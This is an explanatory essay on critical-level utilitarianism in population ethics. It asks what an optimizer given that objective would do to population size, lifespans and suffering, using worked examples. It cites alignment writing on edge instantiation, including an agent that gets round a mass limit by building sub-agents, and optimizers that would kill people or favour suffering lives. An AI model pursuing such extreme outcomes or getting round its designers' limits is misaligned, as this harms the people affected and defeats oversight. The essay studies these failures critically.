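# Critical-level utilitarianism as an objective for an optimizer that shapes populations

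## What is critical-level utilitarianism, and what does it mean to optimize for it?

Critical-level utilitarianism is a theory in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect how many individuals will ever live and how good their lives will be. Under this theory, each life contributes its welfare minus a fixed positive number, called the critical level, and the population with the higher total is better. A life far above the critical level adds a lot to the total, a life at the level adds nothing, and a life below it lowers the total, even if the person living it has good reason to be glad of it.

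The economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson introduced critical-level utilitarianism in 1984 as a way to rank populations, and defended it with Walter Bossert over the following two decades. An optimizer is an agent that searches its options for the one its objective ranks highest and then carries that option out. Suppose such an agent had the critical-level sum as its objective and the power to decide who exists. Nobody has built one, and nobody could supply the welfare figures it would need. The thought experiment is useful because it directs attention to the population that ranks highest, which may look nothing like the pairs of populations that philosophers usually compare.

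### Welfare and the neutral level

In this literature, welfare means how good a whole life is for the person who lives it. In *Population Ethics and the Value of Life* (2005), Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson call a life neutral when it is as good for that person as a life without any experiences. Lives above neutrality are worth living, and lives below it are not. A neutral life is conventionally assigned a welfare of zero. Other conventions are possible, but they change the formulas. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson note in *Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems* (1997) that the economist Partha Dasgupta set neutrality at a negative number, and on his scale adding up welfare no longer gives the total-utilitarian ranking.

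The comparison here is with an empty life, which is different from never having existed. A person can gain by surviving an illness, because survival makes their life longer. But someone who never exists has no interests, so in the economists' view it makes no sense to say that a person gains by coming into existence. They are firm about this, and much of their case for the theory depends on it.

This section sets the neutral level at 0, the critical level at 10 and a good human life at 80. These are round figures for illustration, and nobody has measured them. Only their proportions matter, because multiplying every figure by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. The scale also relies on the strong assumption that a welfare of 5 means the same thing whoever has it. *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2001) considers only human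 populations for simplicity, but adds that the same principles extend to sentient animals. In that case, a 5 has to mean the same for a mouse as for a person.

### The repugnant conclusion

If the critical level is zero, the theory reduces to total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by the sum of everyone's welfare. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit showed that this rule implies what he called the repugnant conclusion: for any population of excellent lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living is better. Parfit began with at least ten billion people, all with a very high quality of life. If there are ten billion and each has a welfare of 80, their total is 800 billion. Total utilitarianism ranks a population at welfare 1 above them if it has more than 800 billion people, and a population at welfare 0.01 if it has more than 80 trillion.

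Blackorby and colleagues prove that the conclusion follows from assumptions much weaker than adding up everyone's wellbeing. Their proof is short enough to work through with numbers, starting with one person whose wellbeing is 80.

1. Add 79 people at welfare 1, leaving the first person as well off as before. If adding a life worth living always makes things better, the result is an improvement.
2. Level everyone out. The eighty people have 159 units between them, a little under 2 each. If an equal distribution is at least as good as any unequal one with the same total, this step makes nothing worse.
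3. Raise everyone to exactly 2. If everyone has the same welfare before and after, and more of it after, that is an improvement.

So eighty people at 2 are better than one person at 80. If we start with ten billion people at 80, the same steps lead to 800 billion people at 2. The steps also work for any positive level below 2, but with a larger population.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the steps, and the three economists reject the first. That step relies on a principle that the philosopher Richard Sikora proposed in 1978 and called Pareto plus. The principle counts existence as a gain to the people added, which the economists think makes no sense. Rejecting it means accepting that adding a life worth living does not always make a population better.

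Some philosophers would rather keep all three steps. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2022) lists R. M. Hare, Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer among those who suggest that the repugnant conclusion may be acceptable. Someone who agrees with them no longer has the main reason to want a critical level above zero.

### The formula

Write w for the welfare of a life and c for the critical level. The value of a population is

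V = Σ (w − c),

with the sum running over everyone who ever lives. An equivalent form is n × (average welfare − c), where n is the number of lives. The critical level gets its name from what happens when one more life arrives and nobody else's welfare changes. If the newcomer's welfare is exactly c, the larger population is neither better nor worse than the smaller one.

Four lives, with c at 10, show how the sum behaves:

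| Welfare of the life | Good for the one who lives it? | Contribution under total utilitarianism | Contribution with c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | yes | +80 | +70 |
| 12 | yes | +12 | +2 |
| 5 | yes | +5 | −5 |
| −20 | no | −20 | −30 |
| Sum | | +77 | +37 |

The two sums differ by 40, which is 10 for each of the four lives. Critical-level utilitarianism is total utilitarianism with a fixed amount subtracted for every life, however good or bad that life is.

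The life at 5 in the third row is worth living. It contains more good than bad, and whoever lives it may well be grateful for it. Yet the sum is 5 lower than if that life had never begun. We can call any life with positive welfare below the critical level a sub-level life. The formula subtracts for every life below the critical level, so a thousand lives at 5 take away 5,000, which is enough to cancel seventy-one good human lives. People sometimes summarize the theory by saying that lives count only above the level, but read literally, that would give the lives at 5 and −20 a contribution of zero each, and misery would count for nothing.

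In the last column, the life at 5 and the life at −20 both subtract from the total and differ only in how much, so zero welfare has no special role. This leads to the best-known objection to the theory, the sadistic conclusion, which is that adding some lives of negative welfare can be better than adding a larger number of lives of positive welfare.

The formula blocks the repugnant conclusion. A life at 1 now contributes −9, so adding such lives lowers the sum, and no number of them can match the 700 billion scored by Parfit's ten billion people at 80. Bossert and colleagues state that a critical-level principle avoids the repugnant conclusion if and only if its level is positive, a result that goes back to 1984.

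### Lives that already exist

Critical-level utilitarianism does not recommend getting rid of people whose lifetime welfare is below the critical level. Blackorby and colleagues call the idea that it does a widespread misconception. In their example, the critical level is 2 and two people are alive, one with a lifetime welfare of 4 and the other with 1, so the sum is (4 − 2) + (1 − 2) = 1. If killing the second person would cut that person's lifetime welfare to zero, the sum would fall to (4 − 2) + (0 − 2) = 0. The critical level is still subtracted for the second person because that person has still lived.

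Now suppose that only the first person exists and we must decide whether to create the second, at a welfare of 1. The sum is 2 without the second person and 1 with them. So it is better not to create this person, even though, once they exist, killing them would be worse than letting them live. Total utilitarianism cannot distinguish the two cases in this way, because it counts a life at 1 as a gain in both.

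For this to work, the formula has to be applied to whole lives. If it were applied year by year, a death would remove a person from the next year's population and could raise the sum.

When two options contain the same number of lives, n, critical-level utilitarianism subtracts the same amount, n × c, from each option's total welfare, where c is the critical level. It therefore ranks them as total utilitarianism does. The critical level matters only when the options contain different numbers of lives. An optimizer that could improve lives but could not change their number would behave the same with a critical level of 0, 10 or 50.

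In a 2001 paper, Blackorby and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit. A parent has a disabled child whose lifetime welfare will be zero without extra resources. If the parent spends those resources on the child, the parent's welfare is 6 and the child's is 5. If the parent instead has a second child and spends them on that child, the parent and the second child each have a welfare of 6, and the first child has 0. Total utilitarianism favours having the second child, 12 to 11, which the paper notes contradicts many people's moral intuition. Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts the critical level c for each person, so the totals become 12 − 3c and 11 − 2c, and helping the existing child is better whenever c is above 1.

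### Where the view came from

Parfit had proposed fixed critical levels. Blackorby and Donaldson (1984), in *Social criteria for evaluating population change*, formalized the idea using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to rank outcomes for a group. They derived a class of rankings from axioms. Their book with Bossert, *Population Issues in Social Choice Theory, Welfare Economics, and Ethics* (2005), examines the rival classes at length and can be read as a defence of this one.

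The most important axiom is existence independence. If some people exist in both of two options, and each is as well off in one as in the other, the ranking of those options should not depend on those people's welfare or on whether they exist at all. Blackorby and colleagues motivate this with a story about a group of humans who leave Earth, settle a distant planet and lose contact for good, so that neither group can affect the other. Under average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by mean welfare, the right decision about the colonists' own future can depend on how many people live on Earth and how happy they are. Under critical-level utilitarianism, the colonists can compare their options by doing the sum for their own group alone.

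Existence independence also explains why the critical level is fixed. By definition, adding one person at a population's critical level produces an equally good outcome. The original members are just as well off with or without that person, so the axiom implies that the two outcomes would still be equally good if any other group, of any size and welfare, replaced those members. The critical level is therefore the same for every population.

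Blackorby and colleagues complete the argument by proving that a ranking is a critical-level ranking with a positive level if and only if it meets the following conditions. It depends only on welfare, is impartial between persons, and has no sudden jumps. In a fixed population, it counts a change as an improvement if the change benefits someone and harms nobody. It has a critical level for at least one population, satisfies existence independence, and avoids the repugnant conclusion. If we replace avoidance of the repugnant conclusion with Pareto plus and the requirement that adding a life not worth living always makes things worse, the level must be zero, which gives total utilitarianism.

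The theorem picks out a slightly larger family than critical-level utilitarianism. Its members may apply an increasing function to welfare before summing, for instance one that gives extra weight to the badly off. The plain sum of (w − c) is the simplest member, but these axioms do not require it. They also do not determine how high the critical level c should be, so 0.001 and 10 are both consistent with the theorem.

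### From a ranking to an objective

Blackorby and colleagues (1997) describe a planner similar to an optimizer that shapes populations. In what they call a pure population problem, the planner has a given amount of a single resource to divide equally, and chooses how many people there will be and how much each will consume. A planner who maximizes average welfare chooses one person, however much of the resource there is. A total utilitarian planner chooses larger populations as the resource grows. With a positive critical level, the best population is smaller than under total utilitarianism, and it shrinks as the level rises.

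That planner chooses two numbers, and everyone it creates has the same capacity to turn consumption into welfare. The optimizer in the thought experiment can choose far more, including which kinds of being to create, how long they live and what their lives contain, within the limits of its resources. We also assume that it knows everyone's welfare perfectly, so that any strange result comes from the objective rather than bad measurement.

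The reason to expect strange results is called edge instantiation in the literature on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Edge instantiation*, a page on the alignment wiki Arbital, hypothesizes that for most objectives one might write down, the highest-scoring option lies at an edge of the space of options and looks like a "weird extreme" to the people who wrote the objective. His first example is a proposal by the researcher Bill Hibbard to give AI systems the goal of making humans smile, intending to make them happy. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough agent would fill all the space it could reach with microscopic smiley faces. The agent would do this without malice or confusion. More faces score higher and smaller faces leave room for more, so the best-scoring face is the smallest possible one.

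He credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general point that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained features to extreme values. The critical-level sum counts only the number of lives and the welfare in them. Freedom, variety, the survival of any existing culture or species, and the length of a life affect the sum only by changing welfare. Where that effect is small or absent, nothing in the sum keeps the optimizer from pushing them to an extreme.

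Critical-level utilitarianism's odd verdicts become a practical problem when an agent can search widely for options. In a seminar, an odd verdict about which of two populations is better only makes the theory somewhat less credible. In public policy, the options are few and mostly familiar. *Critical-Level Utilitarianism and the Population-Ethics Dilemma* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1997) lists some ways people already affect who will live: birth control, child allowances, genetic screening, the education of young women, and war. An agent that could adjust only child allowances might follow the critical-level sum for decades without alarming anyone. Yudkowsky argues that, in general, an agent with few options can look well behaved and then choose something extreme once it can search more widely. Wider search can also make some odd verdicts harmless. An optimizer acts only on its top-ranked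 option, so a bizarre ranking of two mediocre populations does no harm if the optimizer can reach something better than both.

Defenders of critical-level utilitarianism can reply that maximizing Hibbard's smiles goes wrong because smiles were only a stand-in for happiness, whereas they offer their theory as an account of which populations really are better. If they are right, the population that maximizes it is the best one, however peculiar it looks. Yudkowsky grants this conditional. He lists the complexity of human values among his premises, and concedes that if values were simple enough to write down in full, the most extreme solution would be just what we wanted. The formula Σ (w − c) is about as simple as a theory of value can get, though all the complexity is inside w. An extreme maximum therefore does not refute the theory by itself, but anyone who would give the theory to an optimizer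 still has to decide whether that outcome really is the best one or whether the formula leaves something out.

There is also reason to be wary of the critical level in particular, because when designers forbid the one bad extreme they have foreseen, the new maximum is likely to lie at another. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent ordered to fill a cauldron floods the workshop. Its designers then forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, and it stays within the limit by building other agents, which flood the workshop instead. Blackorby and Donaldson were not designing an agent, but the critical level, used as an objective, is a similar patch. It removes the vast population of lives barely above zero from the top of the total-utilitarian ranking, and some other population takes its place.

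## How many lives would the optimizer choose, and how good would they be?

The answer depends on how many resources each life requires. With unlimited resources there would be no best population, because the optimizer could always score higher by adding another life above the critical level. So suppose it has a fixed amount R of a single resource, such as energy or land, and can create only one kind of being. We consider the choice between species later.

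If it creates N lives and shares the resource equally, each life gets x = R/N units and has a welfare of u(x). Welfare rises with x, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. Equal shares are then the best shares, since a unit does more for someone who has little than for someone who has a lot. The optimizer chooses N to maximize

V = N[u(R/N) − c].

### When to stop adding lives

One more life changes the sum in two ways. The newcomer contributes u(x) − c. The newcomer also needs x units, which have to come from everybody else, and each of those units was worth u′(x) to the people who give it up, where u′(x) is the welfare that the last unit adds. The optimizer keeps adding lives while the contribution exceeds the loss, and stops where the two are equal:

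u(x) − c = x·u′(x).

Adding a life is worthwhile only if its welfare is far enough above the critical level to make up for what others lose. Renström and Spataro (2011), in *The Optimum Growth Rate for Population under Critical-Level Utilitarism*, point out the same thing in a model of a growing economy, where the best policy can be to have as few births as possible even though everyone's welfare is above the critical level.

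We can also write V as R × (u(x) − c)/x. Since R is fixed, the optimizer chooses the kind of life that yields the most welfare above the critical level per unit of resource, and creates as many of those lives as R allows.

Suppose, for example, that u(x) = ln x, the natural logarithm, and R = 1,000,000. A life on one unit of the resource is neutral, and each doubling adds about 0.69 to welfare. (This scale differs from the one on which a good human life has a welfare of 80.) Since u′(x) = 1/x, x·u′(x) is always 1, and the condition becomes ln x = c + 1.

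| Critical level | Resource per life | Number of lives | Welfare of each life | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.72 | 367,900 | 1 | 367,900 |
| 1 | 7.39 | 135,300 | 2 | 270,700 |
| 3 | 54.6 | 18,300 | 4 | 73,300 |

When the critical level rises from 0 to 3, the optimizer chooses about a twentieth as many lives, each four times as good. Total welfare falls by four fifths, which a total utilitarian would regard as an enormous waste.

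In the first row, total utilitarianism doesn't produce anything like Parfit's vast population at welfare barely above zero, because a life on less than one unit is bad for the person living it, and spreading the resource too thinly does harm. That protection disappears if a life on nothing is neutral. With u(x) = √x, for example, total welfare is √(N × R), which grows without limit as N grows, so the total utilitarian optimizer keeps adding people. Renström and Spataro prove that for any welfare function that starts at zero and has diminishing returns, N + 1 people sharing a given stock always have more total welfare than N people sharing it. With a positive critical level c and the same square-root function, the condition gives a welfare of exactly 2c, so here the critical level alone prevents the repugnant conclusion.

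### How far above the critical level?

In the logarithmic example, every life ends up exactly 1 above the critical level, whatever that level is. This constant margin is specific to the logarithm. With the square root, the margin equals the critical level c, so it grows as c rises.

*Optimal longevity of a dynasty* (Nakano and Nishimura, 2024) gives a formula that lets us work out the margin for the family of welfare functions u(x) = (x^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ). The number γ measures how quickly returns diminish, and γ = 1 gives the logarithm. With a critical level of c, the best welfare is (1 + c)/γ. If γ is ½, critical levels of 0, 1 and 3 give lives with welfare of 2, 4 and 8.

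If γ is above 1, welfare has a ceiling. Nakano and Nishimura exclude this case because, they say, everyone's contribution would be negative, but for the function they use, that is true only if the critical level is at or above the ceiling. If γ is 2, for example, u(x) = 1 − 1/x, which stays below 1, and the optimal welfare per life is halfway between the critical level and the ceiling. With a critical level of 0.9, the optimizer gives each life a welfare of 0.95. It could make each life better, but beyond that point it gains more by using resources to support additional lives.

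The opposite case is a being whose returns never diminish, so that u(x) = kx for some constant k. Total welfare is then kR however many lives share the resource, and the sum is kR − Nc. Each additional life lowers the sum by c, so the best population is a single individual who gets the whole resource.

### More resources, and the empty population

R does not appear in the condition. If the optimizer has a thousand times as much of the resource, it creates a thousand times as many lives, each exactly as good as before. Blackorby and colleagues call this property homogeneity and think it reasonable, because in their model the resource stands for the carrying capacity of the environment. They also show that it comes close to identifying the theory. Take any rule for choosing a population that uses up the whole resource, has no gaps in the range of sizes it selects, and sometimes selects a population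 above zero. The rule fits some critical-level ranking if and only if it is homogeneous and, whenever it allows an empty population at one amount of the resource, it selects only an empty population at every smaller amount. (Their result covers the versions that transform welfare before summing, and total utilitarianism too.)

Homogeneity may be reasonable for a planner deciding how many people an island can support, but it is stranger in an agent whose resources keep growing. Once lives reach the welfare that the condition sets, this optimizer spends all further resources on creating more lives, even if people hoped that abundance would make lives better.

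Under this theory, the best population can also be empty. An empty population has a sum of zero, and if no attainable life exceeds the critical level, every other population has a sum of zero or less. In the logarithmic example, one individual who receives all 1,000,000 units has a welfare of 13.8. That individual alone is the best population if the critical level is 13, but if it is 14, the best population is empty, and the optimizer leaves the units unused although they could have supported hundreds of thousands of lives that were good for those living them. Blackorby and colleagues think it natural that having nobody alive may be best when the resource is very scarce. In this example, though, the resource is plentiful, and the best population is empty only because the critical level is so high.

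### The repugnant conclusion at the critical level

Without the resource limit, critical-level utilitarianism implies a version of the repugnant conclusion, with the critical level in place of zero. On the earlier scale, with a critical level of 10, Parfit's ten billion people at 80 score 700 billion. A life at 10.1 contributes only 0.1, but more than 7 trillion such lives score higher. At 10.01, it takes more than 70 trillion. However good the first population is, and however slightly the lives in the second exceed 10, the second is better if it is large enough.

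Renström and Spataro attribute this objection to Parfit, who thought the result would be repugnant if the critical level was too low. The objection applies at every positive critical level, though the result we would have to accept varies. With a critical level of 10, it takes 700 lives at 10.1 to match one life at 80. Under total utilitarianism it takes about eight, so 79.3 billion lives at 10.1 would rank above ten billion at 80.

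This conclusion seems less repugnant than the original, which shocks people because the lives in the larger population are barely worth living. A life at 10.1 contains a substantial amount of good. Blackorby and colleagues also note that any population whose average welfare is above the critical level is better than any population whose average is below it. With a critical level of 10, for example, no number of lives at 9 can outrank even one person at 11.

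How reassuring that is depends on the critical level. If c were 0.001, the theory would still formally avoid the repugnant conclusion, because no number of lives at 0.0005 could make up for the loss of an excellent population. But enough lives at 0.002 could, and anyone who finds lives at 0.0005 repugnant will surely feel the same about these. If c were 40, the lives that replaced the ten billion would be at least half as good as theirs, which many people could accept. But then adding someone at 39 would make the world worse. Renström and Spataro attribute this objection to John Broome, who argued that too high a critical level rules out people whose lives are worth living.

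The problem doesn't require huge populations either. Sakamoto (2024), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, illustrates the original version with ten people at a welfare of 10 and 101 people at a welfare of 1. The version at the critical level needs more people, but 7,001 lives at 10.1 are enough to outrank ten lives at 80. Anyone who thinks that a small town of so-so lives could not be better than ten excellent ones will object even at this scale. Others will see nothing to object to, and Sakamoto notes that Zuber and colleagues argued in 2021 that avoiding the repugnant conclusion shouldn't be the main aim of population ethics.

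Whether an optimizer would ever choose such a population depends on its resources and on how much of them each kind of life requires. With unlimited resources, it could create 7 trillion lives at 80 as easily as 7 trillion at 10.1. With limited resources, it would choose lives at 10.1 only if a life at 80 required more than 700 times as many resources, because a life at 80 contributes 70 and a life at 10.1 contributes 0.1. Under total utilitarianism, it would switch once the better life required about eight times as many. The critical level therefore makes the bad outcome much harder to reach by accident.

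The conclusion is still possible, because how many more resources an excellent life takes than a mediocre one is an empirical matter, and an optimizer that designs its own beings could find ways to produce welfare just above 10 with very few resources. Renström and Spataro credit the economist Leslie Shiell with the observation that the conclusion, at zero or at the critical level, follows when we can choose the number of people and their welfare independently. Scarcity makes each depend on the other, in a way the theory doesn't determine.

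### The critical level is paid once, at birth

So far the optimizer has started with an empty world. If people already exist, the formula subtracts c for each of them whether they live on or die. The critical level therefore gives the optimizer a reason to prevent some births, but not to kill anyone.

Take a forty-year-old whose remaining forty years would add 4 to her welfare. With a lifetime critical level, keeping her alive raises the sum by 4, however low her welfare has been so far.

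Suppose the designers instead subtract a critical level of 0.125 for each year lived, which comes to 10 over eighty years. Her next forty years still add 4 to her welfare, but the optimizer subtracts 5 for them. Keeping her alive therefore lowers the sum by 1, so the optimizer would kill her, even though the years ahead are good and she wants to live them. Average utilitarianism can lead to the same problem. Blackorby and colleagues observe that, when applied to a single period, it recommends painlessly killing everyone whose welfare is below average, as long as nobody else is affected.

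A lifetime critical level removes one motive for killing but leaves another, which is that the optimizer might prefer to use an existing person's resources for someone new. The critical level weakens this second motive because it is subtracted for each new person but not again for the existing one. In the logarithmic example, suppose someone's remaining life would take 10 units of the resource and add 2 to their welfare. A total utilitarian optimizer could use the 10 units to support 3.68 new lives at a welfare of 1, a net gain of 1.68, so it would replace the person if nothing else counted against it. With a critical level of 1, the same units would support 1.35 new lives, each contributing 1 after the critical level is subtracted. Their total of 1.35 is less than 2, so the optimizer would let the existing person live.

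The same holds for making lives longer. The paper *Life Extension versus Replacement* examines what critical-level utilitarianism implies when we can either extend some people's lives or replace those people with others. For example, one long life might be worth 160 and two shorter lives 80 each. Total utilitarianism ranks the long life and the two shorter lives as equally good. With a critical level of 10, the long life scores 150 and the two shorter lives score 140 together.

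Most people will welcome a preference for keeping people alive. In an optimizer that can choose how long its beings live, however, it has an odd consequence. Suppose that lifetime welfare is the sum of welfare in each year, that every life lasts T years, and that each year takes y units of the resource and yields ln y. The optimizer can then afford N = R/(Ty) lives, and the sum works out as

V = (R/y) × (ln y − c/T).

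A lifetime critical level of c has the same effect on the quality of a year as a yearly level of c/T, and the best welfare per year is 1 + c/T. If c is 10, the best welfare per year is 2 for ten-year lives and 1.125 for eighty-year lives. For lives of ten thousand years it is 1.001, almost the same as under total utilitarianism. Longer lives also increase the sum. An optimizer that controlled lifespan would therefore create very few beings and give them immensely long lives. Each life would be thousands of units above the critical level, although each year would be about as good as a total utilitarian would make it.

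This is a clear case of the edge instantiation that Yudkowsky describes, because the critical level sets a standard for whole lives but not for any part of them. A defender can reply that ten thousand mildly good years make a wonderful life, or deny that welfare simply adds up over time. The obvious repair is a yearly critical level, which would maintain the quality of each year but would also lead the optimizer to kill the forty-year-old.

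### What planners do in growth models

In the examples so far, the resource is a stock to divide. In a real economy, people also produce things. Economists have built models in which a planner with critical-level preferences chooses consumption, investment and population together.

In Renström and Spataro's model, each generation lives for one period, and the planner sets the rate of population growth somewhere between a physical maximum and a minimum at which only accidental births occur. The planner may not remove people, because no axioms support that. A newcomer now costs what they consume minus what they add to output. If we write m for that added output, the stopping condition becomes

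u(x) − c = (x − m)·u′(x).

When m is larger than x, the right-hand side is negative. The planner may then create people below the critical level because their work benefits the rest of society, and Renström and Spataro acknowledge that this can extend to lives not worth living. For instance, with a critical level of 10, a person with welfare of −2 contributes −12, so creating them raises the sum if their work adds more than 12 to the welfare of others. Total utilitarianism also allows creating miserable people if their work benefits others enough, and it is worse in this respect because it would create this person for any benefit above 2.

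In the model, a total utilitarian planner always chooses the maximum long-run rate of population growth, and a planner who maximizes average welfare chooses the minimum. A critical-level planner chooses a rate strictly between the two only if the critical level falls within a certain range above zero. The planner chooses the maximum if the level is below that range and the minimum if it is above. Within the range, a higher critical level raises consumption per person and slows population growth but leaves capital per person unchanged.

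Renström and Spataro present this as a partial answer to Parfit and Broome, but it answers a different question. They treat maximum population growth as the repugnant conclusion, but in their model people can live comfortably while the population grows as fast as it can. An intermediate growth rate doesn't guarantee that anyone's life is good.

Even when the best long-run rate of population growth is moderate, the path to it is extreme. If capital per person starts too low, the planner holds births at the minimum until capital has built up, then moves at once to the long-run rate. If capital starts too high, population grows at the maximum rate until the surplus is gone. A permanent improvement in technology raises the long-run rate of population growth and lowers consumption per person, because newcomers become more productive and adding them takes fewer resources. This differs from the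 fixed-stock case, where abundance left the quality of lives unchanged.

These results rely on discounting, which gives less weight to the welfare of later generations. The model has no solution unless the discount rate exceeds the maximum rate of population growth. But Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, found that their axioms rule out discounting. They later weakened the axioms to allow it, and Renström and Spataro use that version. Their solution therefore does not apply to an optimizer whose objective is the original theory.

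Later models change the critical level. Renström and Spataro (2013), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, let it vary over time, and in a model of economic take-off they make it depend on the parents' welfare. A level tied to the parents' welfare rises with living standards. It also violates existence independence, since the parents' welfare now affects whether a child should exist, even if the choice makes no difference to them. Even with such a level, Renström and Spataro (2019), in *Population growth*, still find that better technology raises the optimal fertility rate. Long-run fertility falls with better technology only in a version where the economy is decentralized and people's consumption affects other people.

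Nakano and Nishimura's planner instead chooses how many generations of fixed size will live before the dynasty ends. In the simplest case, the planner has a stock of 150 units, with no production or discounting, and a generation that consumes one unit is exactly at the critical level. This is the earlier problem with generations in place of individuals, and the answer has the same form. The planner ends the dynasty after about 55 generations, each consuming 2.7 units.

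With production, the dynasty may last forever, but whether it does can depend on a very small difference in the economy. Two of the cases without discounting have the same productivity and differ only in a parameter for how strongly output responds to capital. The planner keeps the dynasty going indefinitely when the parameter is 0.992 but ends it after 117 generations when it is 0.991. No economist could measure that parameter so precisely for an actual economy centuries ahead, so an optimizer in this position would be deciding whether humanity continues based on a difference too small to measure.

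Nakano and Nishimura call the planned ending an "altruistic termination" and describe it as a mercy when the future holds only misery, but their model doesn't support that description. A generation can fall below the critical level while its members' lives are still good for them, as they say elsewhere in the paper. In the case with 150 units, the final generation lives exactly as well as the first and is not below the critical level. The planner ends the dynasty there because another generation would have to take its share from the others.

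When later generations can be made well off, the present generation may be the one that suffers. Nakano and Nishimura find that in a version where capital is productive enough and the dynasty lasts forever, the first generation's consumption falls towards bare subsistence as the planner's discounting approaches zero. The planner accepts leaving that generation far below the critical level because its sacrifice makes so many later generations better off.

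## When does the objective rank suffering lives above good ones?

Like total utilitarianism, critical-level utilitarianism can permit suffering when other people gain enough from it. Critical-level utilitarianism can also rank suffering lives above a larger number of lives that are only slightly good, even when nobody gains from the suffering.

If the critical level is 10, a person whose life is terrible, at a welfare of −50, contributes −60 to the sum. A person at 2 contributes −8, so eight of them contribute −64. All eight have lives worth living, but adding them lowers the sum by 4 more than adding the one person who suffers, so an optimizer that had to do one or the other would add the sufferer.

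Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, gave the name "sadistic conclusion" to the claim that, when we add people without affecting anyone already there, "it can be better to add people with negative welfare rather than positive welfare".

In general, suppose one option adds m lives at a welfare of −s, and the other adds k lives at w, where w is positive but below the critical level c. The suffering lives contribute −m(c + s) and the good lives contribute −k(c − w), so the suffering lives rank higher when

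k(c − w) > m(c + s).

Since c + s is always larger than c − w, this requires k to be larger than m, so the theory never ranks suffering lives above an equal number of good ones. The table gives the smallest number of good lives that ranks below a single life at −50.

| Welfare of each good life | c = 5 | c = 10 | c = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 56 | 11 | 3 |
| 9 | never | 61 | 3 |
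| 30 | never | never | 10 |

Raising the critical level, c, puts a wider range of good lives below it and reduces how many of them it takes to rank below one life of suffering. With c at 40, ten people at 30 rank below one person at −50. As c rises further, the ranking depends almost entirely on how many people each option adds, with fewer ranking higher. Lowering c increases the number of good lives needed. At 0.001, it takes more than 50,000 to rank below the one life at −50, but a level that low gives almost no protection against the repugnant conclusion.

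Unlike some rival theories, critical-level utilitarianism does not count adding a suffering life as an improvement in its own right. Blackorby and colleagues describe two people with welfare of 6 and −14, whose average is −4. Adding a third person at −2 raises the average, so average utilitarianism ranks the larger population higher, although the newcomer's life is bad and nobody else benefits. With a positive critical level, adding a person at −2 always lowers the critical-level sum.

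### Two definitions

Arrhenius also states a stronger version, in which any population where everyone has negative welfare is better than some population where everyone has positive welfare. Critical-level utilitarianism implies this too, because each life with positive welfare below c lowers the total, and enough of them will lower it below the total for any population of suffering lives. With c at 10, a billion people at −1,000 contribute −1,010 billion, while 127 billion people at 2 contribute −1,016 billion. The theory therefore ranks a billion lives of torment above 127 billion lives worth living.

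Blackorby and colleagues' 2001 definition of the sadistic conclusion is close to this stronger version, which compares whole populations. Average utilitarianism avoids the conclusion on their definition, because a population with a positive average always ranks above one with a negative average. It does not avoid it on the definition about additions, which Sakamoto uses. Suppose ten people each have a welfare of 10. Adding a hundred people at 1 lowers the average to about 1.8, while adding one person at −1 lowers it only to 9.

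The choice of definition makes no difference for critical-level utilitarianism, because the people who exist in both options don't affect the comparison. It does matter for some theories proposed as replacements.

### When would an optimizer act on this ranking?

If the optimizer can leave the population as it is, it will, because adding nobody contributes zero, which is higher than both −60 and −64. The sadistic ranking affects its choice only when every acceptable option adds lives below the critical level.

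Suppose a region has a million people, each with a welfare of 80, and needs a new power source, which would add 100,000 to their combined welfare. Only two designs are available, and both would create jobs that lead to more births. Under the first, 1,000 additional children are born and exposed to a pollutant that causes a painful lifelong illness, giving each a lifetime welfare of −50. The second leads to 8,000 additional children in a crowded settlement, each with a lifetime welfare of 2. The critical level is 10.

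| Option | Gain to existing people | Contribution of the new lives | Change in the critical-level sum | Change in total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First design | +100,000 | −60,000 | +40,000 | +50,000 |
| Second design | +100,000 | −64,000 | +36,000 | +116,000 |

The optimizer builds the first design. The existing residents are equally well off under either design, so they gain nothing from the children's illness. The optimizer accepts the illness to avoid creating 8,000 people whose lives would be worth living. A total utilitarian would choose the second design by a wide margin.

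The result depends on the optimizer having no other options. If the power source were worth less than 60,000, the optimizer would build nothing. If the optimizer could lift the 8,000 children from 2 to just above 2.5, it would choose the second design. Better still, it might find a third design that affects no births. A more capable optimizer finds such alternatives more often, so this problem tends to shrink as the search widens, unlike the extreme outcomes that Yudkowsky worries about.

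An optimizer may be able to prevent only some of the births that would otherwise happen. Suppose the critical level is 10 and the optimizer can pay either for medical screening that would prevent 1,000 births at −50, or for contraception that would prevent 8,000 births at 2. Screening raises the sum by 60,000 and contraception raises it by 64,000, so the optimizer pays for contraception and lets the 1,000 suffering people be born. Health ministries with fixed budgets make similar choices, though without welfare figures.

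Replacing the screening with a treatment does not necessarily help. If the treatment raised each of the 1,000 people from −50 to 9, it would add 59,000, which is less than the 64,000 gained by preventing the other births. The optimizer would therefore leave the 1,000 in misery to prevent those births. This differs slightly from the sadistic conclusion but has the same cause. The theory counts each life at 2 as a loss of 8, and preventing enough of those losses can outweigh relieving severe suffering.

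The previous section described people whom a planner creates below the critical level because their work benefits others. In such cases, too, the optimizer may have to choose between one miserable worker and several mildly content ones. If the critical level is 10, one overworked being at −50 can do the same job as eight beings at 2, and the job is worth more than 60 to everyone else, the optimizer chooses the overworked being. It would instead choose a worker above the critical level, or a machine with no welfare, if either could do the job with the same resources.

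### Why a constant level can't avoid both conclusions

Bossert and colleagues point out that no constant critical level avoids both the repugnant conclusion and the sadistic conclusion, because avoiding the first requires a positive level and avoiding the second requires a level of zero.

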